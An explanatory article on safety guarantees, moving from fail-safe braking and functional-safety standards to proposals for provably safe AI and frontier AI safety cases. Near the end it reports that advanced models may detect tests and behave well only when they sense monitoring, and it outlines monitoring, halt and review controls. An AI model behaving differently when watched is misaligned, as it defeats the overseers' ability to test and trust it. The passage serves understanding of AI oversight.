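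The strongest guarantee comes from a simple component that can take over. Suppose the radar measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a short program brakes whenever a stationary obstacle is too close, whatever the camera's model predicts. A car travelling at speed $v$, with a reaction delay $t$ and a deceleration $a$, needs a distance of

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, this is about 17 metres. If the program always brakes at that distance or sooner, the car cannot hit a stationary obstacle that the radar detected in time. The proof says nothing about how the camera's network works, so the network can have any number of weights.

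The proof depends on the radar, the brakes and the road. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 4 m/s², the car needs 27 metres to stop, so a program that waits until 17 metres brakes too late. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who steps out ten metres ahead. The manufacturer can use the wet-road figure all the time, but the car will then also brake for obstacles that a driver on a dry road could easily have avoided. A takeover also needs a safe state to move to, which a slow car can usually reach by stopping but an aircraft in flight cannot.

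### What functional-safety documents ask for

Functional safety is the engineering of protective functions such as automatic braking. Its general standard, IEC 61508, has four integrity levels. For a function in frequent use, level 2 allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, the same limit as in the claim about the braking camera. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the standard recommends against AI from level 2 upwards, because AI can make it harder to show that software is correct, predictable and testable. Among the safety standards the paper considered, the one exception was ISO 26262 for road vehicles, which did not mention AI.

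Newer documents offer guidance on using AI safely. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It classifies uses by the type of AI and its effect on the system. The protective measures it discusses include supervising the AI to keep it within safe limits, switching to another component, and using diverse redundant parts. It also warns that a model that keeps learning drifts away from its tested behaviour.

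TR 5469 states that the performance of machine learning is difficult to guarantee, and it imposes no requirements. Ladkin points out that courts may still treat such a document as a guide to good professional practice. The safety-certification company exida (2025) expects the next version of IEC 61508 to turn the contents of TR 5469 into requirements.

Ladkin's main criticism is of the structure that TR 5469 assumes, in which a learned model holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm queries it to produce an output such as a prediction. NASA's modified F-15 had a different structure. A neural network that continued to adapt in flight was part of the controller, which sent commands to the control surfaces and engines. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469's reasoning does not automatically apply to such systems. The objection is weaker for the braking camera, where a model detects pedestrians and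 ordinary software decides when to brake.

Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2025) were harsher in the title of their investigation of TR 5469, *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*, presented at a reliability conference in Turin.

The successor to TR 5469 is a series called TS 22440, which a joint working group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing, according to BSI, the British standards body. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3, which gives examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, Part 3). exida reports in the abstract of a talk on the series that the work is taking longer than expected, and asks whether the proposed methods suit the task or crucial ones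 are still missing.

Car manufacturers already have a document that sets requirements for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 (ISO, 2024). It explains how to apply ISO 26262, an earlier standard that does not cover AI, to AI systems. As a "publicly available specification", ISO/PAS 8800 needed less international agreement than a full standard.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024, covering systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA asks applicants to define the operating conditions precisely, show that the data cover them, and quantify how much worse the model could perform on new data. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more formal guidance.

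### Can anyone guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe?

A braking system has one job and an obvious failure. A general-purpose model can write code, advise a patient or operate a computer, so it is much harder to list what could go wrong. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending mathematical proof to such systems. Their approach has three parts:

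- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

The stopping-distance rule is a small example. The equation of motion is the world model, "do not hit a stationary obstacle" is the specification, and a few lines of algebra serve as the verifier. The proof covers every output of the camera's network, including outputs that no test would have produced. This coverage is the programme's main attraction, because random tests cannot rule out failures that are rare or caused by hostile inputs.

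Critics mostly object to the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a mathematical description, not to the physical world, and that many of the threats people worry about are too complex to describe accurately enough. The wet road is a small example of this problem, since the algebra was right but the car would still have crashed.

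Supporters can reply that a world model may include uncertainty, and that a cautious one can assume the worst road surface. That works for roads because engineers know roughly how slippery they get. For a chatbot that must not help anyone build a weapon, the world model would have to predict what people do with an answer, and the specification would have to define "help". Under a very cautious world model, the chatbot could satisfy the specification by refusing every question about chemistry, but it would then be useless to chemists. Better automated provers would make verification easier, but would not show which assumptions about people are true. For now, the programme looks most promising where the possible harm follows simple, well-measured rules.

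In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* found no practical way to give quantitative safety guarantees for general-purpose models. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still treated verification and the safety assessment of whole systems as research priorities.

Developers have meanwhile begun to adopt the safety case without such guarantees. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had urged governments to encourage companies to write and share them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) said that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing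 frontier AI risk* reported that the company had introduced safety cases and reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The September guidelines combine training against misbehaviour, isolated computing environments and live monitoring. If each layer failed in one run in 100 and the failures were independent, all three would fail together in one run in a million. As with the cameras, a shared cause of failure could make the true rate much higher. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly detect tests and adjust their behaviour. Such a model could pass its alignment tests and also behave well whenever it detects signs of monitoring. OpenAI's guidelines call for engineers to look for this behaviour, but there is no measured rate that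 a safety case could use as the braking example uses its blind spot.

People who want to continue a training run also have a reason to overlook flaws in their own safety case. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's Chinese news report on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, describes several checks on this. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for gaps in it and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and a newly discovered flaw that could invalidate the safety case triggers a plan to pause every affected run. All the reviewers mentioned in the news report work for OpenAI, although internal oversight bodies can read the safety case and auditors must have enough access to check it.
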